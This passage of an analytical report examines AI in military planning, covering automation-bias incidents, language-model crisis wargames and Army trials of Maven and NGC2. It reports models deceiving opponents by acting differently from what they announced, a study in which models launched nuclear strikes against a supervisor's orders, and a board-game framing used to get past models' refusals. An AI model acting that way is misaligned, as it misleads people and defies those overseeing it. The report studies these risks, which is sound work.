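*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) gives the most direct account of a military staff relying on a machine's advice. In July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame set in the Pacific at the U.S. Army War College. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of lessons from earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but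 required resources that the team did not have, and the players noticed this only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The team had anchored on its first plan, judging later ideas by their distance from it. Staffs also anchor on plans made by people, and this team might have done the same with a colonel's sketch. Wilcox and Metcalf had no comparison team that received the same flawed plan from a person, so the game cannot show how much the machine's authority contributed to the anchoring. The remark about the machine suggests that its authority influenced at least one player.

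In Wilcox and Metcalf's second example, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists wrote policy responses to an imagined Chinese cyberattack, again using Donovan. They proposed a much less aggressive policy than the software first recommended, but neither they nor the software mentioned Taiwan until the human running the exercise pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. That is far more than one exercise with a 2024 model can establish, particularly as the strategists missed Taiwan too. The exercise does show that a staff and its software can miss the same thing, and that checking the software's text would not have revealed the omission.

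### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen in total.

| Incident | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Main findings |
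|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | An aircraft climbing at moderate speed | A fighter was descending to attack | Under four minutes | The system's data were right, but the crew misread them under stress |
| Patriot and Tornado, 23 March 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | The missile was attacking their battery | About one minute | Classification rules were too broad, and training had not prepared the crew for false alarms |
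| Patriot and Hornet, 2 April 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A missile was coming | None after the launchers were ready, because firing was automatic | The crews relied on largely automatic operation and on software they had learned to trust |

The machine's measurements on the Vincennes were mostly sound. The crew concluded that the airliner was diving at a fighter's speed, although it was climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Part of the explanation is confusion over the track numbers that Aegis, the ship's combat system, gives each aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the airliner was first numbered 4474, but the software matched it with a track from another American ship, USS Sides, and changed its number to 4131. The software gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere.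 When Captain Rogers of the Vincennes asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was approaching at 360 knots.

Reassigning the number was a design fault. The software did what its programmers intended, but it left people talking about the wrong aircraft. The display made the mistake harder to notice because it did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. People then wrongly reported a descent and did not check it against the data in front of them. An up or down arrow on the display might have prevented these errors, but better radar would not have.

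The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected the system's output. The Navy's account also includes the opposite mistake, made by Captain Carlson of the Sides. He had correctly judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture.

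Rear Admiral Fogarty led the investigation. The Defense Secretary approved its findings that August and had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 miles an hour. The first official account had repeated the crew's mistakes, which is a reason to be cautious about early reports of any wartime accident.

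In the Patriot cases, the machine itself was wrong. It classified the Tornado as a missile because the aircraft's flight path met criteria that were too broad. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the battery had no link to the wider air picture. The crew saw a threat to itself and had a minute to act. In the Hornet case, the system displayed a false missile track. A headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready.

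Horowitz and Kahn describe the 2003 accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which the practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed. Commanders had chosen those settings and trained crews to rely on the software, although the word "bias" suggests a weakness in the individual operator. An operator who follows such training may be doing exactly what the organisation intended.

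### Why the evidence points in different directions

Experiments can isolate a cause. Horowitz and Kahn could give people identical advice and change only the description of the adviser. But the stakes were tiny. Cadets at West Point received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for taking part, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody. Higher stakes might make people check advice more carefully, or stress might make them check it less.

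The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a commander would tolerate in a fielded system. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. People who rarely see a mistake stop looking for mistakes, so a test with frequent mistakes may underestimate over-reliance on an accurate system. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, so they could not measure how often a participant missed an aircraft because the software had raised no alarm.

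Accident investigations deal with real crews, fear and equipment, but they start with a failure, so they cannot show how often people fail. For every wrong approval that kills someone, there may be hundreds of correct refusals that nobody records. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. That case is famous because it was dramatic, so it is no better than the Vincennes as a guide to how often people judge a machine's advice correctly.

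Differences between the situations explain some of the disagreement. The Australian cadets ignored wrong labels when they could see the object for themselves, and the West Point cadets could compare the advice with their own first answer. The Patriot crews had a radar track, the machine's classification of it, and little time to find anything else. People resist wrong advice more easily when they have independent information and time to use it, and a theatre staff often has the time but lacks the information.

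### Do the proposed remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results are the best evidence for it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background and practice scores, neither of which predicted who would follow wrong advice. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test three years after the civilians, so the experiment cannot show that a particular course caused their advantage. The earlier survey even suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it takes people from ignorance to overconfidence.

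The content of training also matters. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but too little of it covered false alarms. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to see models fail in training before using them in operations. They did not test this proposal, but it fits the Patriot findings. Training also has to continue when the model changes, because staff who have learned the old model's weaknesses may look for them in the new one and miss others.

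Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested can change how they respond to its advice. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they were told the adviser had passed extensive tests, and in 4.6 percent when they were told it was still being tested. Comparable civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. However, the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by believing what they were told. Information about a system's quality helps users only if it is true for the system they are using and the conditions they are using it in.

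The evidence for more detailed explanations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. But according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most useful detail is probably a fact that could prove the advice wrong, such as whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, because it gives an officer much more to check than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

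None of these experiments tested a forced delay by itself. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with worse pictures and always came last. A delay helps only if the reviewer can use it to find something out, and it is more of a problem in some jobs than in others. A 30-second pause on each of 1,200 recommendations a day would take ten hours of reviewers' time, which a theatre staff might accept, but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide would lose half of that minute.

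A simpler safeguard may be to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult the software. Participants in both aircraft experiments had to give their own answer first, which may be one reason they seldom followed wrong advice. The wargame team, by contrast, asked the machine first. Nobody has yet compared the two sequences in these military tasks, although it would be easy to do.

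The more independently two reviewers judge, the more the second one helps. Suppose each misses 20 percent of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 percent. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, both miss 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12 percent. On the day of the Vincennes accident, Carlson was effectively a second reviewer. He had his own radar and reached the right answer, but he didn't speak up, so his judgement didn't help. A second reviewer therefore needs both a separate source of information and a duty to report a judgement before hearing the first reviewer's.

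Organisations can also collect the information that accident reports leave out. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint officers to record system flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for other mishaps. If these officers also recorded the recommendations that people correctly refused, commanders could estimate how often human review catches a bad one.

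### People without machines also err

People would still make errors without the machine. In one breakdown of the Australian results for clear footage, cadets who saw no label decided wrongly 21.8 percent of the time. They did worst with an unusually shaped camera. When this camera replaced a rifle in the hands of a person in military clothing, and the label on the screen was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 to 32 percent, which means most cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. On the Vincennes, a system that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft without further confirmation might have saved 290 lives.

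A fair test would therefore compare people alone, software alone, and people with software on the same cases. Lushenko cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A team loses accuracy if the person overrules a good machine at random, and is only as good as the machine if the person approves everything.

An invented example shows why this is hard to settle permanently. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and alert reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better version makes 20 errors in 1,000, but the reviewers have grown used to its being right and catch 5, so 15 get through. The headquarters accepts fewer wrong recommendations than before, even though its reviewers now catch 25% of them instead of 80%. Then the enemy introduces a new decoy, or a new model arrives with different weaknesses,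 and the software again makes 100 errors. If reviewers still catch 25%, 75 errors will get through.

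## Language models playing out simulated crises

Officers who review a machine's plan are more likely to catch its mistakes if they know which ones to expect. Since 2024, researchers have been testing language models for one such mistake, a tendency to push a crisis towards war. They give a model the role of a national leader or adviser, describe a crisis and ask for a decision. The model picks an action from a list or writes one in its own words. In longer games, a program or a second model works out the consequences and the players move again. The researchers then score how far each player escalated, meaning how much it raised the level of force or threat.

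### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 turns, and another model described the results. An action that calmed the crisis scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. One nuclear attack adds as much to the score as 15 acts of posturing, so an average score does not show which happened.

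All five models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, which found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that a model launched against its supervisor's orders.

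Those simulations had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The players advised the American president, first on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon and then on how to respond after it misfired and killed Chinese personnel.

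People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' answers depended on which model the researchers used and how they asked. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they had to write out a discussion among the advisers or simply state the decision. The simulated advisers hardly responded to one another, whereas in a real staff an objection from the logistics officer may stop a bad plan. Giving the simulated advisers different backgrounds did not reproduce the differences between real players.

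Newer models have replaced all of these, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, publicly announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and Payne gave each a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models could not see.

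| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached "tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached "strategic threat" (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Turns in which its action matched its announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, the figure that made headlines. That level includes every option from 450 upwards, and those at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. Some of those games may therefore have involved a threat but no strike.

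The game also added accidents, which could only escalate. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals include them as if the models had chosen them. Gemini chose one of the three full nuclear wars. The other two were accidents that replaced less severe actions chosen by GPT-5.2, and without them GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the table would be zero.

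The models misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of force, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. In one game it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but threatened the opponent's cities instead. Payne had built the game to allow bluffing, but the models bluffed without being told to.

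In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Four games is a small sample, and a player with an even chance of winning each one would lose all four about 6 percent of the time. The deadline games also had different stories. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, so the story may have mattered as much as the deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with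 LLMs* (2026) provides some independent evidence that deadlines matter. In its 320 games, war broke out every time the players knew when the game would end, while letting players communicate cut the rate of war to 42.5 percent.

### The same crisis, asked again

A staff that asks a model for advice will usually ask only once, so it matters whether the model would give the same answer again. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked models for free-form responses to a crisis and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The answers changed when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they reran it unchanged. GPT-4 was the least consistent model. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

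*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied which country the model advised, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Scale AI sells planning software to the Pentagon, but the researchers published the scenarios and answers so others can check them.

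Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

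If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing that recommendation. If two headquarters ask the same question separately, there is a 32 percent chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that only one receives the recommendation. Each might then assume that the model consistently gives the answer it received.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer five times for 72 percent of the questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often. The country affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea were nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with about 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some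 of the difference between countries may be realistic, since their nuclear doctrines differ, but the experiment cannot show how much.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt in both cases. An American and a Japanese staff could therefore buy the same model and receive different advice. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

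GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests themselves:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns against another nuclear power | Tactical level in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play 12 to 20 turns against another nuclear power | Tactical level in 100% of games |
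| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93–100% of runs |

The rows count different things, because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when it answers a single question. Still, the rates range from under 2 to 100 percent, so no single number describes how readily GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons.

### Why the models escalate

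In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat. Payne suggests that later training, in which people rate a model's answers, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could override.

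League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players who set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side the objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. They also point out that their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves, so they cannot tell which one prevented escalation. A few hundred runs of one model, varying the two separately, could separate their effects.

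Payne's rules fit their suspicion. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat against cities gained little until someone had reached the tactical level. The models did not know the values behind the options, but they could see what happened after each turn. A player trying to win had good reason to escalate and no reason to make a symbolic concession. These incentives weaken the claim that the models cannot back down, but they do not explain the 2 percent and the 93 percent in the other studies, where the models answered only once and so had no earlier turns to learn from. Training and game design probably both contribute.

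### Fiction, menus and authority

A model may also escalate because it treats the exercise as fiction. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The prompt never mentioned civilians and said that the model's leaders expected it to win. A model that launches under these conditions might well refuse in a real crisis, which weakens predictions about real advice. It does less to weaken concerns about wargames, because an officer who asks a model to play the enemy also gives it an invented situation, a role and a goal.

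Restricting models to a fixed list of actions is another problem. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 19 percent of their answers to escalation questions. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original list left out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information, which leaders rely on in real crises. But commanders also choose from short lists, so giving models one is less artificial than it seems.

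Critics also point out that no military lets a chatbot decide on war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes it, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. But a model can affect a decision without any authority, as it did when the War College team stuck with Donovan's unworkable plan despite having full authority to reject it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that the danger lies in leaders' own blind spots, which AI can amplify while flooding them with information.

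Staffs and intelligence agencies already use language models to draft plans, as that team did, and to play wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes a system in which language models play open-ended wargames with intelligence officers. In November 2025 a model played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The organisers' report, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), concludes that the model put sustained pressure on the human players. The model chose its moves using weights that the designers had assigned to Russian priorities, so the attachés were partly playing against the designers' view of Russia. Park and colleagues cite crisis simulations like Payne's as a sign that language models may become important in automated planning.

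### Do newer models behave differently?

Newer versions have also replaced the models that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested. None of the three studies ran the same game on successive generations of a model, so their results cannot show a trend. The difference between tests could by itself explain why Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the tactical level in Payne's games while Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' test.

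The little evidence on late-2026 models is informal. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same scenario. The larger Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern, so a test of one model is poor evidence about closely related models and even poorer evidence about its successors.

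### Consequences for theatre planning

These percentages do not measure the probability that a real war turns nuclear, or show that a headquarters with Maven is more likely to start one. The tests did not cover most theatre decisions, such as which front gets the tanker aircraft.

The results matter most when a model plays the enemy. Suppose a staff is considering a blockade meant to make the enemy withdraw. If the model never made a concession, like those in Payne's games, the blockade would fail every time, and the staff might conclude that it needs more force. If the model behaved like Fitoussi's Sonnet 5.5 in the role of China, the staff might expect no response to its own attacks. More runs would not reveal either mistake, just as they would not reveal a wrong missile range in a simulation.

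Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin lists the danger that the same model may both play the enemy and act as referee. If it wrongly treats a blockade as unworkable, it will play an enemy who resists and then rule that the resistance succeeded. Matlin's rule is reasonable for high-stakes plans but too strict for brainstorming, where a staff only wants enemy moves that it had not considered and can judge each one for itself.

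When a staff uses these games for more than brainstorming, the easiest check is to have an officer who knows the enemy play the model's role in some of them, from the same starting point. The staff can also include withdrawal and negotiation among the available moves, vary the deadline and the wording, and have a person referee. If the blockade works against the officer but never against the model, the staff has found an assumption to investigate before it asks for more ships.

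## Military exercises and trials with units

An exercise puts a whole headquarters in the field with its own radios, data and software. After a few days people are tired, equipment is dusty and reports arrive late, so an exercise can reveal faults that the DASH experiments in Las Vegas could not. A laboratory experiment can give two teams the same problem and compare their plans, but armies rarely repeat an exercise without the new software, so they can't tell how much of the result the software caused. They also seldom publish the scores. The units playing the enemy are rarely free to win, because a headquarters knocked out on the first morning would learn nothing for the rest of the week.

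### How the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven

After its disappointing first experiment with Maven in August 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps kept repeating the trial. Its quarterly Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and worked up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco gives some of the credit to the corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, who judged the developers by how efficiently the staff handled targets, not by whether they had delivered the planned features. The developers could therefore drop ideas that failed. Soldiers at first doubted that AI was any use to the artillery, but they changed their minds after using the software.

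By 2022 Maven was moving from exercises into real operations. The corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February, and Palantir engineers accompanied the corps on several deployments. Kurilla took over Central Command the same year. According to C4ISRNet, he introduced elements of Maven there.

The corps's clearest measurement is the time taken for a "target pass", in which software finds a possible target in sensor data and staff send it digitally to a unit that can fire. General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said in August 2024 that a pass now took less than a minute, after a slow start in 2020. The figure does not show how much of that minute a person spent checking the target. Despite the speed, Cogbill gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, and warned that it could lead users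 to the wrong conclusion. His grade is more credible than most praise for Maven because he was a leader of the unit that helped build it.

The corps changed its software, its procedures and its people's skills at the same time, so the faster pass cannot be credited to AI alone. A staff that practises the same task every three months would improve with any reasonable tool. Giving an experienced team the old tools again for a day would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

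### Twenty people or two thousand

The best-known result of Scarlet Dragon is a large reduction in the staff needed for targeting. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps, with a cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The 2003 cell dealt with targets that might soon move or disappear, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

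Probasco gives no source for either number. The corps had a formal agreement with the research team and supplied data from Maven, so it may well be the source of the comparison. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison in 2024. CSET did the same in 2026, citing only Probasco, but described the 2,000 as a team that the work had "required". The three publications therefore amount to one piece of evidence.

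The two figures may not cover the same kinds of people. "Benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included everyone who supported the cell, and the number seems closer to the size of a whole air operations centre than of one group inside it. The 20 were only the people in the corps's own cell, who also relied on outside help, including company engineers and satellite operators. If, hypothetically, 180 outside supporters were added to the 20, the ratio would be ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

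Probasco does not define the performance that the corps matched, which could be the number of targets, the time taken for each or the share hit. The 2003 cell worked during a war, with aircrews and civilians at risk, whereas the corps fired at practice targets. Satellites, commercial imagery and networks had also improved greatly in twenty years, so a staff with modern communications and no AI might have needed far fewer than 2,000 people. The comparison supports the claim that a small cell with Maven can run a fast targeting process, but not that AI made each person a hundred times as productive.

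Army leaders want units to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Linking the combatant commands

The main theatre-wide trials are the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which link several combatant commands. NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, and US Northern Command ran the first four. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over with the fifth in 2023 (CDAO, 2024). The experiments take place quarterly, and CDAO lists all eleven combatant commands, every service and several allies as participants. A trial at this scale could show what happens when a crisis in one region takes tanker aircraft or missiles away from another.

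The published results do not show whether it did. CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023) gives the aim of the sixth experiment, held from 5 June to 26 July 2023, as faster, better-informed decisions with a human in the loop. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had a "minimum viable capability" for joint command and control, the project GIDE supports. It declined to explain what this included, and Palantir would not confirm whether Maven was part of it (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Two months later, *Pentagon Concludes 9th Global Information Dominance Experiment for CJADC2* (Cooper, 2024) credited the ninth experiment with delivering an initial version of the capability. Nobody outside the Pentagon can judge whether the capability worked without a description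 of it.

The thirteenth experiment, in spring 2025, had a more tangible result. Officials kept some of its data-sharing nodes in the Pacific for operational use, according to an internal document seen by DefenseScoop (2025). The nodes were presumably useful, but the document describes the progress only as a move "closer to" real-time two-way data flow and gives no figures for speed or reliability. The AI office also started a series of smaller experiments, GIDE X, on integration problems that can keep operators from making full use of what the larger ones produce, as MeriTalk reports. After two years of quarterly trials, it was evidently still difficult to get data from one command's systems into another's.

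### Next Generation Command and Control and the security memo

The Army has published more about NGC2, which combines a common data layer with applications. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tried a complete set of radios, computers and software in five exercises called Ivy Sting, starting in 2025. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested a rival company's software on equipment it already had. The software, hardware and terrain all differed, so the Army could not fairly compare the two trials.

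In September 2025 Anduril, which led the Colorado team, announced that soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions with the system. But in an internal Army memo dated 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) publicised Chiulli's risk rating, which was based on the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access.

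Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press coverage, lists the main faults. Any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. The live-fire success is consistent with the memo, because the howitzers could hit every target while an intruder read the fire orders, and without a record the staff might never have found out.

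The Army replied that it had reduced the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, Reuters reports. The Army and both companies had an interest in the programme's success.

Later trials provide some evidence of change. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August 2026 every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before use. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The Army now has the kind of monitoring that the memo found missing, but it is less clear whether it would catch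 a careful intruder. In May 2026 a "red team" of friendly attackers used cyber and electronic attacks against the division in a larger exercise, Ivy Mass. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes the attacks and the exercise's goals, such as a shorter time from detection to decision, but gives no results for either.

### Nine days in the Mojave Desert

The largest trial of NGC2 was Project Convergence Capstone 6, in July 2026. The 4th Infantry Division fought a live opposing force for nine days at Fort Irwin, California. Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the programme, reported nearly 9,000 soldiers in six brigades and more than 2,000 fire missions, or about nine an hour. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) describes the time to reach a target as "measured in minutes to seconds". That range is too wide to show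 how fast the system was, and the article gives no time for the older systems or count of missions aimed at the wrong place.

Outside reporters also attended, which is unusual for these trials. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on four days at the exercise and conversations with dozens of soldiers and others involved. Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but said that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets.

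Welch, by contrast, reported that connectivity stayed strong under constant attack. Both accounts could be accurate if the network worked well on average but failed in particular places. Good average connectivity would still not help a company commander whose tablet had gone blank.

Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, told reporters that the common map was what "really worked" (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). He said that seeing friendly troops and suspected enemy positions let the division fire and move faster. Much of this benefit comes from sharing data and would exist without AI. The trial is therefore better evidence for a common data layer than for the models that run on it.

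More than 100 assessors collected data during the exercise. On 29 July, the day it ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to expand, though the assessors can hardly have finished analysing the data by then. Ellis was more careful in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), calling the system "functional but not optimized". The Army was then asking Congress for nearly $4 billion for the next year's work, which gave its leaders a reason to declare success early. By September, III Armored Corps was receiving the basic version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Ceder (2026) reported in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* that the pace of further deliveries depends on funds.

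### Trials over longer distances

Four other trials in 2026 covered distances closer to those of a theatre. The accounts of them come from the Army itself: Bailey (2026), in *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*; Blanco (2026), in *The Brain of the Battlefield*; Marshall (2026), in *I Corps validates multi-domain fires during Operation Courage Lethality*; and DVIDS (2026), the military's media service.

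| Trial | Who took part | Task | Published result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Surge 2, February | 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii | Send target data digitally from observers to guns | Faster than three months earlier, no figures | Bailey, for the programme office |
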